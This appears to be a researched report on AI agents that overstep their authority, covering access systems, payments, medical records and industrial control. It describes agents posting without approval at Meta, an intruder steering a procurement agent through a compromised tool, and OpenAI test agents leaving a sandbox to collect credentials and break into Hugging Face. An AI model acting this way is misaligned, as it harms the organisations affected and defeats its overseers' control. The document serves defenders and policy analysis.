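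The identity provider in the scenario checked only the agent's account, not whether the manager was entitled to appoint administrators. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that this is a general weakness of current access systems. A person may instruct one agent, which passes the work to a second, which calls a tool. The access system typically considers only the most recent caller and judges each request separately.

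Tallam proposes checking the whole chain and allowing only actions that every member could take. This would stop the mistake if the manager had no power to appoint finance administrators. If she did, the change would go through even though the agent had misunderstood her. Tallam has measured the part of the design that makes these decisions but has not yet tested the full system against a live agent benchmark.

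### The Meta incident of March 2026

In an incident at Meta, people gained access they should not have had, although the AI agent involved changed no permissions itself. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

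The advice was wrong, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed it. As a result, engineers could access company and user data they had no clearance to see. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* puts the exposure at nearly two hours. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

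Meta confirmed the incident and said nobody had mishandled user data. Engadget adds that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and that Meta's internal report mentioned other issues that contributed to the breach. Nobody has said publicly what these were, so it is unclear how much of the exposure resulted from the bad advice. Most of the coverage repeats The Information's report and Meta's statements, so further articles add little confirmation. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1471*, sensibly uses "reportedly" and "allegedly".

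Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". NDTV also quotes her as arguing that the engineer who acted on the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks. She said that a disclaimer identified the author as a bot, and that the employee's own reply on the thread showed they knew this.

The agent took an unauthorised action when it posted on the forum without approval from the engineer who used it, though Clayton is right that a person made the change that exposed the data. Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, reports that the answer was meant only for that engineer. Because the agent posted it directly, the engineer had no chance to read the advice first and perhaps notice the error.

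This agent never used any permissions on the data, so tightening them would not have restrained it. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* observes that the agent needed only a person who trusted it. A company that limits an agent to giving advice still has to consider what its staff can do with that advice.

### Agents that handle accounts and access

Meta had also given an AI support assistant direct power over customers' accounts. On 31 May 2026, according to Krebs on Security (2026), word spread on Telegram that the assistant would add an email address to an Instagram account during a password reset. A video showed an attacker connecting from near the victim's home town, asking for a reset and telling the assistant to link a new address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attacker could then set a new password.

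Meta later disclosed that attackers had taken over 20,225 accounts, as ThaiCERT's *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026) reports. The recovery system had not properly checked that the address belonged to the account. Meta said the AI tool worked as intended and the fault was in a separate piece of code, according to techyes' *Meta ai support chatbot exploit instagram accounts* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report.

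This was a crime, so it is only a comparison here. The attackers could not redirect a password reset themselves, so they used the recovery system, which could, as a confused deputy. If Meta's explanation is correct, a better-behaved model would not have helped, because the missing check was outside the model. The same gap would also have let through an assistant's accidental mix-up of two customers. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Reuters, November 2026) reported that Meta employees feared something similar about the company's Muse agent. After it took actions no one had requested, they asked in internal posts whether it was confusing conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These concerns were not established findings.

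Companies also use agents in their own security teams. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists products such as Microsoft Security Copilot that help staff sort suspicious emails and respond to incidents, and reports that agents can also begin containment in near real time. Containment often means disabling an account or cutting a computer off from the network, which requires powerful permissions. That these products exist does not show how many companies let them act without human approval. None of these reports describes an agent that assigned the wrong role in a company's own identity provider, so the case of the forty contractors remains hypothetical.

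### Commands that move physical equipment

Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It runs power stations, dams, water treatment works, factory lines, fire controls and door locks. The main official advice on using AI in such systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US government's civilian cyber agency, wrote it with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries.

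An operator in a control room might use a screen to raise the target pressure in a water main. The supervisory software sends a message to a controller, a small industrial computer near the pump. The message contains the address of a setting and its new value. The controller stores the value and speeds up the pump until a sensor shows the new pressure.

The controller normally acts on any correctly formed message from an approved station. The basic form of Modbus, a common industrial protocol from the 1970s, has no field for a password or signature, so a message contains no proof of who sent it. Newer protocols can require such proof, but plants keep equipment for decades. Controllers also need to act immediately for safety, because an operator who must close a valve in an emergency cannot wait for a second approval. Plants have traditionally protected themselves by restricting who can enter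 the control room or reach its network, so in practice a connection to the right network can serve as a credential.

An agent that can use an approved station inherits this trust. Suppose a water company asks such an agent to reduce electricity use, and the agent lowers the target pressure overnight. The new value is within the permitted range, so the controller accepts it. But the agent doesn't know that a hospital on a hill needs the higher pressure, and the hospital's taps run dry. An experienced operator might send the same message on a night when the hospital had its own supply.

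PocketOS got its data back because a copy existed elsewhere. Engineers can also restore a controller's program and settings from a copy, but doing so does not repair a burst pipe or recover a chemical that has reached a river. Some commands are easy to reverse. An operator can close a circuit breaker that an agent opened, but the people on that circuit have still spent an hour without power. A 48-hour delay like Railway's would make many physical controls useless.

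### Independent safety shutdown systems

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a protection that most office software lacks. On a boiler, it might consist of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve on the fuel line, all separate from the equipment that normally runs the boiler. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the safety controller closes the valve, whatever the ordinary controls are doing. The two systems are kept separate because a single fault should not be able to both cause the danger and disable the protection.

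This shutdown responds to pressure regardless of anyone's authority, so it works the same way whether the cause is a broken part, a tired operator, an intruder or an agent with a valid login. An agent that misjudges the boiler cannot get past the limit by finding another credential, as long as none of the credentials it can reach lets it alter the safety system.

That condition can fail because engineers need some way to change the limits and to bypass a shutdown function during tests. If they do this from a workstation that an agent can also use, the protection falls within the agent's blast radius, as PocketOS's backups did. CISA and its partners list bypassing safety processes among the significant risks of bringing AI into operational technology.

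A shutdown system also protects only against the dangers its designers identified. It would probably not react to low pressure at the hospital, because the water main is in no danger. A shutdown leaves the plant in a safer state but doesn't restore normal service, and operators may need a long time to restart the plant.

### What CISA and its partners advise

The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology. They give this advice because AI may not be reliable enough for critical industrial decisions, and because a model can produce plausible but false information that an operator then acts on. They also say humans remain responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection of people and property from physical harm.

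CISA and its partners are less strict about ordinary control. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved, but do not ban it. They warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and that AI systems may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. If an AI system changes the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human involvement at set points. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

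Another recommendation is to remove the agent's access altogether. The plant sends its data out to the AI system, which has no standing connection back into the plant. The agent then cannot lower the water pressure, however badly it misjudges the hospital's needs. This works for a system that predicts when a generator will need repair, but not for one meant to run the generator.

The agencies acknowledge that keeping a person in charge has its own weaknesses. Staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. False alarms distract them, and they may miss a danger that the AI has also missed. CISA and its partners therefore want operators to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. At Meta, an employee also stood between an agent and a sensitive system, but this did not prevent the exposure. A plant operator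 who can read an independent gauge has a better chance of catching bad advice.

The guidance is voluntary. It leaves some technical problems open, including whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for industrial use. Separate guidance from the Five Eyes agencies covers AI agents more generally.

### AI in plants today

Most AI in operational technology is not an agent in the sense used here. According to CISA and its partners, the systems closest to the machinery typically use predictive models, which learn from data to estimate values or spot faults. Some modern controllers run small versions of these models to detect anomalies or balance loads. Companies usually use language models in their business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant, and the agencies list agents there as a way to improve business processes. Because their list mixes established and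 potential uses, it shows roughly where the technology fits but not how many plants have adopted it.

This separation may weaken as suppliers build AI into industrial devices, because some of these devices need an internet connection for the AI to work. A plant could acquire such a feature in a routine equipment upgrade. The agencies advise operators to make suppliers disclose these features and to keep the ability to switch them off.

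The guidance contains no example of an AI agent damaging physical equipment. The overnight pressure change and the agent at the boiler are hypothetical. The absence of examples is only weak evidence that such damage has never happened, because the guidance dates from December 2025 and companies share information about AI security incidents with CISA voluntarily.

An agent in the business offices could also affect a plant through the company's main identity provider. Remote engineers often enter the plant's network through a gateway computer. If the gateway accepts logins from that provider, a mistaken role change like the one in the finance scenario could admit forty contractors to the control network. A plant can prevent this by keeping a separate user directory for its control systems, though someone then has to maintain both directories.

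## What changes when an agent can move money or alter medical records?

An entry in a payment system or medical record takes effect because other people act on it, and they act on it because of who made it. A bank sends money because a manager released the payment, and a nurse gives a drug because a doctor signed the order. An agent that can make such entries benefits from the trust the bank places in the manager and the nurse places in the doctor.

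### From instruction to settlement

Take the clerk and the manager who pay a company's suppliers. A £12,000 bank transfer goes through five steps:

1. The clerk enters the amount and the supplier's bank details.
2. The manager releases the payment, and the company's software sends the instruction to its bank with the company's credential.
3. The bank checks the credential, the balance and any limits on the account, and screens the payment for signs of fraud.
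4. The bank takes the money from the company's account and sends the payment through the system that connects it to the supplier's bank.
5. The supplier's bank credits the supplier, and the two banks settle what they owe each other, usually through accounts at the central bank.

The company can normally cancel the transfer by itself until step 4, but after that it needs someone else's help. A payment becomes final when the payment system's rules no longer let the sender or its bank take it back, which bankers call settlement finality. If the company schedules the transfer for next Tuesday, someone has several days to notice a wrong account number. With an instant transfer, steps 3 to 5 take seconds. If an agent controls both the clerk's and the manager's user accounts, it also completes the first two steps in seconds, and the payment may be final before any person has seen it.

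| | When the payer can no longer recall the payment | How the payer might get the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The payer can usually dispute it for weeks or months. | The bank that issued the card refunds the customer and may reclaim the money from the merchant. |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds, once the banks have processed it. | The payer's bank asks the recipient's bank, which usually needs the recipient's consent or a legal order. |
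| Blockchain transfer | Once the network confirms it, often within seconds or minutes. | The recipient chooses to send it back. |

Banks already have a process for reversing card payments, which makes cards look like the safest way for an agent to pay. According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), an analysis of agent payments by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the card's issuer generally refunds the customer first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant has enough evidence that the customer authorised the payment. The firm notes that it is not settled what counts as such evidence when an agent made the purchase.

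Card networks also have trouble classifying these payments. Their rules distinguish a purchase by the cardholder from a charge by the merchant, such as a monthly subscription. An agent's purchase may fit neither description, as the law firm FBT Gibbons explains in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. In a cardholder's purchase, a person is expected to take part at the time of payment. A subscription charge refers back to an earlier purchase from the same merchant, which may not exist if the agent picked the merchant. By April 2026, Visa's public rules covered agents explicitly, while Mastercard's public processing rules didn't mention them.

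### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth about $250,000 in an irreversible transfer. The agent controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and promoted a memecoin, a token people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble. A user on X asked it for 4 SOL, then worth about $350, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent instead sent 53 million of its own tokens, about 5% of the total supply, according to ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350*.

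Reports of the loss range from $40,000 to $442,000. The higher figure is what the tokens would have been worth at their peak, after the story had attracted buyers. The lower figure is around what the recipient got by selling them all within about 15 minutes, because such a large sale pushed down the price.

The agent later posted that it had meant to send four dollars, which doesn't match the amount the user had asked for. Like the PocketOS agent's "confession", the post is text that a model produced after the event. ITC.ua also mentions one user's guess that the agent's software misread millions of tokens as thousands.

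Whether the transfer was unauthorised depends on what the agent's creator, Nik Pash, had approved. He advises other developers not to give agents guardrails or tell them what they must not do, so he probably accepted that his agent would hand out tokens, but he is much less likely to have approved a gift of this size. The wallet had neither a transfer limit nor staged approval, both of which Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) describes as standard protections in banking and automated trading. A limit of a few hundred dollars per transfer would have limited the loss whatever caused the error. The case is a poor guide to how often agents misdirect ordinary bank payments, since Pash was running a public experiment with his own token.

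### The procurement agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), describes an invented company that buys from hundreds of suppliers. The company uses a procurement agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, when it installs the agent. Over time, the company's other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it.

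An intruder then takes control of a tool that the agent uses. The tool seemed low-risk, so presumably nobody had guarded it closely. The intruder uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests, and the agent carries them out with its own permissions, as a confused deputy. The intruder can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The guidance doesn't describe a particular theft, but the intruder could use these combined permissions to have the agent replace a supplier's bank details in the contract and then approve the next invoice. A member of staff who compared the payment with the contract would find that they matched. If she emailed the purchasing department to make sure, the agent would reply that the new details were correct. Both checks would fail because the agent supplied the information for each. The logs would show the procurement agent editing a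 contract, answering an email and approving a payment, as it does every day. The agencies warn that such logs "appear legitimate and delay detection".

The agent in this scenario could cause the same loss without an intruder. It could misread a supplier's email about a new bank account and update the contract itself, and the records would still agree with each other. Separation of duties would help in both cases, provided the person approving the payment confirms the bank details through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a phone call to a known number. The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a category that approving supplier payments is hard to fit into.

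### Recording what a customer has authorised

A bank or shop that receives a payment request from an agent can check the agent's credential, but the credential doesn't show what the customer wanted. Several companies are building schemes to record what the customer authorized in a form that software can check.

The most detailed public scheme is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added payments that an agent makes while the customer is away. Google gives the example of buying tickets for a limited run as soon as they go on sale. Suppose a customer wants two such tickets for no more than £150 in total. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

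1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment, which set out the customer's limits.
2. A separate approval screen shows the limits to the customer, who authorises them. The specification forbids this screen from relying on a language model. The signed mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
3. When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
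4. The agent signs "closed mandates" for this exact basket. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the customer's limits, and the merchant does the same for the purchase. If both accept, the payment goes ahead and each side issues a signed receipt.

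If the agent tried to pay £400, the check in step 5 should fail even though the agent's key is valid. When the customer is present, the process is simpler because the customer approves the finished basket directly. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the customer approved and what the merchant offered.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, developed with Google, uses a similar chain of signed records to provide evidence that an agent stayed within the limits a person set. Both companies have given their schemes to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body best known for replacing passwords with passkeys, and its members are still working on common standards. Agent payments have already begun, and TechRound reports that Mastercard and Santander completed Europe's first live one within a regulated bank in March 2026.

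### What a valid mandate leaves unproved

The limits in an AP2 mandate let a merchant check that a purchase matches what the customer signed. AP2's specification says they let the merchant check that it matches "the User's intent", but the two can differ because the agent drafts the mandate and can make a mistake before the customer signs it. If the customer asked for refundable tickets and the agent left out that condition, the customer may approve the draft without noticing. Every later check will then succeed, and the signed record will support the merchant.

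In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when somebody causes such errors on purpose. AP2 protects a mandate after signing, but not the product listings, tool results and messages from other agents that determine its contents. The researchers listed 48 threats, rated eight as high risk in at least one system configuration, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. No complete public version of AP2 was available, so they had to build their own test system. Their results therefore show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a real bank.

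Even a perfect agent sometimes couldn't tell whether a purchase was within its limits. de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, give the example of a resort whose website lists a nightly rate, says that it includes a compulsory charge, and leaves out tax. An agent with a fixed budget can read the whole page and still not know whether the stay fits. Their automated rules could establish the full price at only 18 of the 330 online shops they assessed. An audit found that the rules sometimes missed terms that a page did state, so the true number may be higher. Their company also has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues also observe that before the purchase, only the agent keeps a record of the terms it saw.

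A mandate can also remain valid after the reasons for it no longer apply. According to an individual proposal published through the IETF, which develops internet standards, Verifiable Intent's limits on merchants, payees and amounts don't tie a payment to conditions at the moment the agent makes it. A café's mandate to restock its freezer every Friday would remain valid after the freezer broke down, which is a smaller version of the problem with Shajari's trading agent.

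AP2 leaves some practical matters for later, including how one agent passes a mandate to another and how the parties should use the evidence in a dispute. The schemes are still better than giving an agent a card number, because the merchant and the payment company both enforce the spending limit, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment.

### Reading a chart, drafting an order and signing it

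An electronic health record holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, allergies, medications and notes. Hospital staff also use it to give each other instructions, called orders, for drugs, tests and referrals.

An agent that can only read the record may breach the patient's privacy or give a doctor a misleading summary, but it can't change the patient's treatment by itself. An agent that can draft an order puts it in a queue, where it has no effect until a clinician approves it. Signing the order makes it active, and it then appears on the pharmacy's list of drugs to prepare and the nurse's list of drugs to give.

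The pharmacist and the nurse act on the order although neither decided that the patient needed the drug. They haven't examined the patient for that purpose, and a busy ward couldn't function if they reopened every decision. They take the signature as evidence that someone with the training and legal right to make the decision has made it and will answer for it. The pharmacist still checks for unsuitable doses, allergies and dangerous drug combinations. The nurse makes sure the right patient gets the drug at the right time, often by scanning barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband. The scan compares the drug with the order, so it can't reveal that the order itself is wrong.

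If an agent signs an order through a doctor's account, the order looks the same to the pharmacy as any other from that doctor, so the pharmacist has no reason to check it more closely than usual.

### How a wrong entry reaches the patient

A hypothetical agent updates allergy lists before appointments. One patient's record lists a severe penicillin allergy. A recent note mentions that penicillin caused no reaction, but the sentence is about the patient's brother. The agent takes it to be about the patient and deletes the allergy entry.

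Three weeks later, the patient arrives at the emergency department with pneumonia, and a doctor who has never met him orders a type of penicillin. The software compares the order with the allergy list and gives no warning. The pharmacist looks at the same list and prepares the drug. The barcodes match. The nurse might ask the patient about allergies, which would be the first check that doesn't depend on the altered entry. If he is too ill to answer, the first sign of the mistake may be the allergic reaction. As with the procurement agent's contract and email, most of these checks rely on the same source, even though they seem independent.

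An agent could add a penicillin allergy to the record of a patient who doesn't have one. Doctors would avoid penicillin and might choose a drug that works less well or has worse side effects. Nobody would have an obvious reason to question the entry, and other hospitals could copy it into their own records.

A wrong drug order can cause harm much sooner. Potassium is a common treatment for patients whose blood contains too little of it, but too much can stop the heart. A pharmacist will probably catch a dose that would be absurd for anyone, but is less likely to notice a normal dose that the agent ordered for the wrong patient.

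### What tests on electronic records have measured

MedAgentBench (Jiang et al., 2025) was an early test of agents in a simulated medical record system. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that two doctors wrote its 300 tasks and that the records came from 100 real patients, with identifying details removed. An agent might look up a test result or order potassium for a patient whose level is low. It has up to eight rounds to finish each task.

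The test provides little evidence about harmful orders. Only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, as *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out, and the server acknowledges each order without saving it. The grader therefore scores the agent's request rather than any change to the record. In a second version of the test, which gave agents better instructions, a memory and more convenient tools, GPT-4.1 completed 91% of the tasks.

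Scores fall sharply on longer work. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real consultations between general doctors and specialists. The tasks take an average of 27 tool calls. The server carries out the agent's orders, so the researchers can inspect the resulting record. Of the 12 models tested, GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts in only 28% of tasks.

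A task counts as failed if the agent misses any required element, such as one item in a monitoring plan, so these figures don't mean that GPT-5.5 would harm more than half its patients. Liu and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. Most failures in placing orders came from agents that described the correct order in their notes but never created it.

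A missing order can still hurt someone, because a doctor who reads in the notes that the patient is to start a blood thinner may assume the pharmacy has the order. False statements in the notes are a more direct danger. Opus 4.6 wrote that one patient was not taking a type of stomach medicine, although the chart listed it, and another clinician could rely on that statement when choosing a treatment.

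Testing an agent only once also hides how much its orders can vary. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. It used two models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, each at two levels of output randomness. At the higher level, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model placed orders in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in every one. In 28 of those tasks, the differences affected clinical content such as the dose or the substance to be tested. The benchmark often gave quite different orders the same failing mark. At the lower level, neither model's orders varied in clinical content under the same measure. Much larger models may behave differently, so the study is more useful as evidence that hospitals should repeat such tests than as an estimate of the risk.

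*PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores safety separately, but it tests agents that talk to patients, not agents that write orders for staff. Depending on the agent, 56% to 99% of conversations passed its clinical safety test. In one failure, an agent told a patient to stop taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, without advising the patient to confirm this with a clinician. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) recommends reporting how often harmful behaviour occurs and how severe it is, instead of combining everything into one score. MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench don't provide such figures for harmful orders.

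These tests also measure how well an agent does its work, not whether it stays within its authority. In each task the agent has instructions to do the work, so ordering the wrong dose is a mistake within those instructions. A test of unauthorised action would have to include orders that the agent can technically sign but is not approved to sign, and count how often it signs them.

It is also hard to say how much hospitals let agents write without sign-off. In the most familiar products, software drafts a note from a recorded appointment or a reply to a patient's message, and a clinician edits and signs it. Hospitals set the permissions for anything beyond this in their own systems, where outsiders can't easily see them. A required signature is also a weaker safeguard if a tired doctor approves forty drafts at the end of a shift without reading them properly.

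### Noticing, reversing and paying for an error

A company usually discovers a wrong payment fairly soon, because its staff compare the accounts with bank statements and the supplier who didn't get the money complains. By then, it is far too late to recall an instant or blockchain transfer. Medical records have no such routine for exposing a wrong entry, so a deleted allergy entry can go unnoticed for years, until a doctor needs the information.

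The medical entry is easier to correct than the payment. A clinician with the right access can restore the allergy entry without needing a bank or a stranger to agree, and record systems normally keep the earlier version. But the hospital also has to find out who acted on the wrong entry and which other hospitals copied it. A payment error is fully reversed if the money comes back, but correcting the record can't take back a dose that the patient has already received.

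The patient bears the physical harm from a medical error, even if the hospital or its insurer later pays compensation. When an agent makes a payment error, someone other than the agent has to cover the loss. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that US law doesn't allow anyone to hold the agent itself responsible. A company whose agent sends an instant transfer to the wrong account will usually lose the money unless the recipient cooperates.

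When an agent makes a mistaken card payment, who bears the loss may depend on the brand of card. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. Read literally, this treats a customer whose agent booked the wrong flight like one who booked it by accident. American Express has instead promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, TechRound reports. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment processor Worldpay, describes the division of losses between merchants, card issuers and agent platforms as largely unresolved outside plain fraud. Visa added duties for agent platforms in October 2026 but no separate dispute rules for agents, according to Chargeflow, which sells chargeback software. The UK Treasury closed a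 consultation on agent payments the same month and had not published a response by mid-November.

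## Why can an agent's unauthorised action look the same as a cyberattack?

An AI agent that oversteps its authority during a legitimate task can leave the same traces as an intruder. This complicates what security engineers call attribution, which means establishing who or what carried out an action. Attribution was already difficult because intruders hide, and it has to happen before anyone can settle who should pay for a wrong transfer.

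Suppose a security analyst at an insurance company gets an alert at 2:10 a.m. An account that normally produces monthly reports has logged in with a valid key, listed every table in the customer database, copied 80,000 records to a storage service outside the company, and changed the contact details on 300 policies. A thief may have bought the key, the insurer's own agent may have done all this while cleaning up duplicate customer records, or another company's agent may have found the key online and used it for a task the insurer knows nothing about. Either agent would be a stray agent, meaning one that takes unauthorised actions while pursuing a task somebody legitimately gave it.

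| What the log contains | Why an intruder might do it | Why a stray agent might do it |
|---|---|---|
| A login with a valid key | He stole or bought the key. | It came across the key and tried it. |
| Commands that list every table | He is looking for something worth stealing. | It is looking for the data its task needs. |
| Records copied to an outside service | He plans to sell them. | It wants to process them with a tool the database lacks. |
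| Changed contact details | He wants to redirect insurance payouts. | It is merging customers it takes for duplicates. |

A log entry usually contains a time, an account, a network address, a command and its result, but has no field for the reason. Investigators have traditionally inferred the reason from the actions. Someone who lists all the accounts on a network, collects passwords and moves from one machine to the next is probably attacking it, because hardly any employee needs to do this for ordinary work. This inference is weaker for agents, which may search for credentials because a command failed, as one did at PocketOS.

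### The first response

The analyst can act before she knows whether a thief or an agent used the key. She revokes the key, isolates the machine that used it, compares the records with a backup to see what changed, and warns the customers whose data left the company. Revoking the key stops further use by either one, and the copied records are exposed in both cases.

She also has good reason to assume she is dealing with a thief rather than a stray agent. A false alarm would interrupt some work and wake a few colleagues, but waiting could give a thief an extra hour to copy the rest of the database. The organisation that runs the agent, its operator, may start with the same assumption. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems in July 2026, it declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour. The source turned out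 to be agents it was testing.

### What logs do to the odds

Bayes' rule explains why collecting more log entries may not answer the question. It gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should shift the odds between two explanations:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if it was an intruder ÷ probability of the evidence if it was a stray agent)

The numbers that follow are invented. Leaving other explanations aside, the analyst thinks from experience that an intruder is four times as likely as a stray agent, so she starts with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of an intruder. She estimates a 30% chance that an intruder with this key would leave logs like these, and the same chance for a stray agent.

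4 × (0.30 / 0.30) = 4

The log entries haven't changed the odds, and another ten thousand wouldn't either if both explanations made them equally likely. Her 80% still reflects only what she believed before she opened the logs.

She then asks the team that runs the insurer's agents to search its session records. The team finds the same export, at the same second, in the record of an agent that was merging duplicate customer entries. She estimates a 90% chance of finding such a match if the agent was responsible, since records are sometimes incomplete, and a 1% chance if an intruder was responsible, since he would have had to forge the record or control the agent.

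4 × (0.01 / 0.90) ≈ 0.044

The odds are now about 22 to 1 in favour of a stray agent, and the probability of an intruder has fallen from 80% to about 4%.

If the team had searched and found nothing, the same estimates would give 4 × (0.99 / 0.10), or almost 40 to 1 in favour of an intruder. But the search would cover only the insurer's own agents. The agent might belong to another company, and the analyst wouldn't know which company to ask. Even if the team found a match, an outsider could have planted the instruction in a document the agent read, so the team has to check what went into the agent as well as what it did.

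When the logs don't show whether an intrusion was a cyberattack or an agent's unauthorised action, an analyst's conclusion depends heavily on how likely she thought each explanation was beforehand. An analyst who has never heard of one company's agent breaking into another company will start out thinking that explanation very unlikely. If she doesn't consider it at all, no amount of evidence will lead her to it. Hugging Face was close to this position in July 2026.

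### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where AI developers share models and datasets. On Thursday 16 July, it disclosed that it had dealt with an intrusion into its production systems earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through the software that processes datasets, collected credentials, and moved between internal systems over a weekend. The company had already revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the route the intruder had used. It advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the intrusion to the police.

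Hugging Face had worked out that the attacker was an AI agent system, because thousands of actions came from many short-lived machines. It did not know which model was behind them or who was running it. It assumed that somebody wanted to attack it, and named two possibilities: a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider's restrictions.

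This assumption was reasonable at the time. OpenAI later called the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, and said their conduct resembled the coordinated attacks of traditional intruders. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described an unidentified attacker who had used an agent to run the intrusion from start to finish. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, called it a cyberattack by an automated AI agent. That description of events remained correct after the operator came forward.

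During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from somebody preparing one. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

The agents belonged to OpenAI and had left a closed test environment where the company was measuring their ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI did not know this when it read about the intrusion, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. OpenAI dates this message to 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives 16 July, based on a conference talk by the company.

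On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to the test but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face again so that it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July.

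Hugging Face could not have told from the server name alone whether OpenAI was running the attack or had been broken into, because a company's server can appear in an attacker's trail in either case. OpenAI was both attacker and victim, since its agents had also attacked its own infrastructure. The credentials were more informative because each company had found them independently. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* presents the victim's and the operator's accounts together as a lesson for defenders, and neither account alone would have fully explained the incident.

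Fortune (2026) stresses that OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. It had received warnings earlier. On 27 June, its staff investigated an alert, linked it to the same kind of test, and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. An operator's records can help distinguish an agent's action from a cyberattack only once somebody checks them, and OpenAI had little reason to compare its records with a break-in at another company.

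### The scale of the incident

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The total covers the whole campaign, including steps the agents took on other companies' systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

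OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test and a related test.

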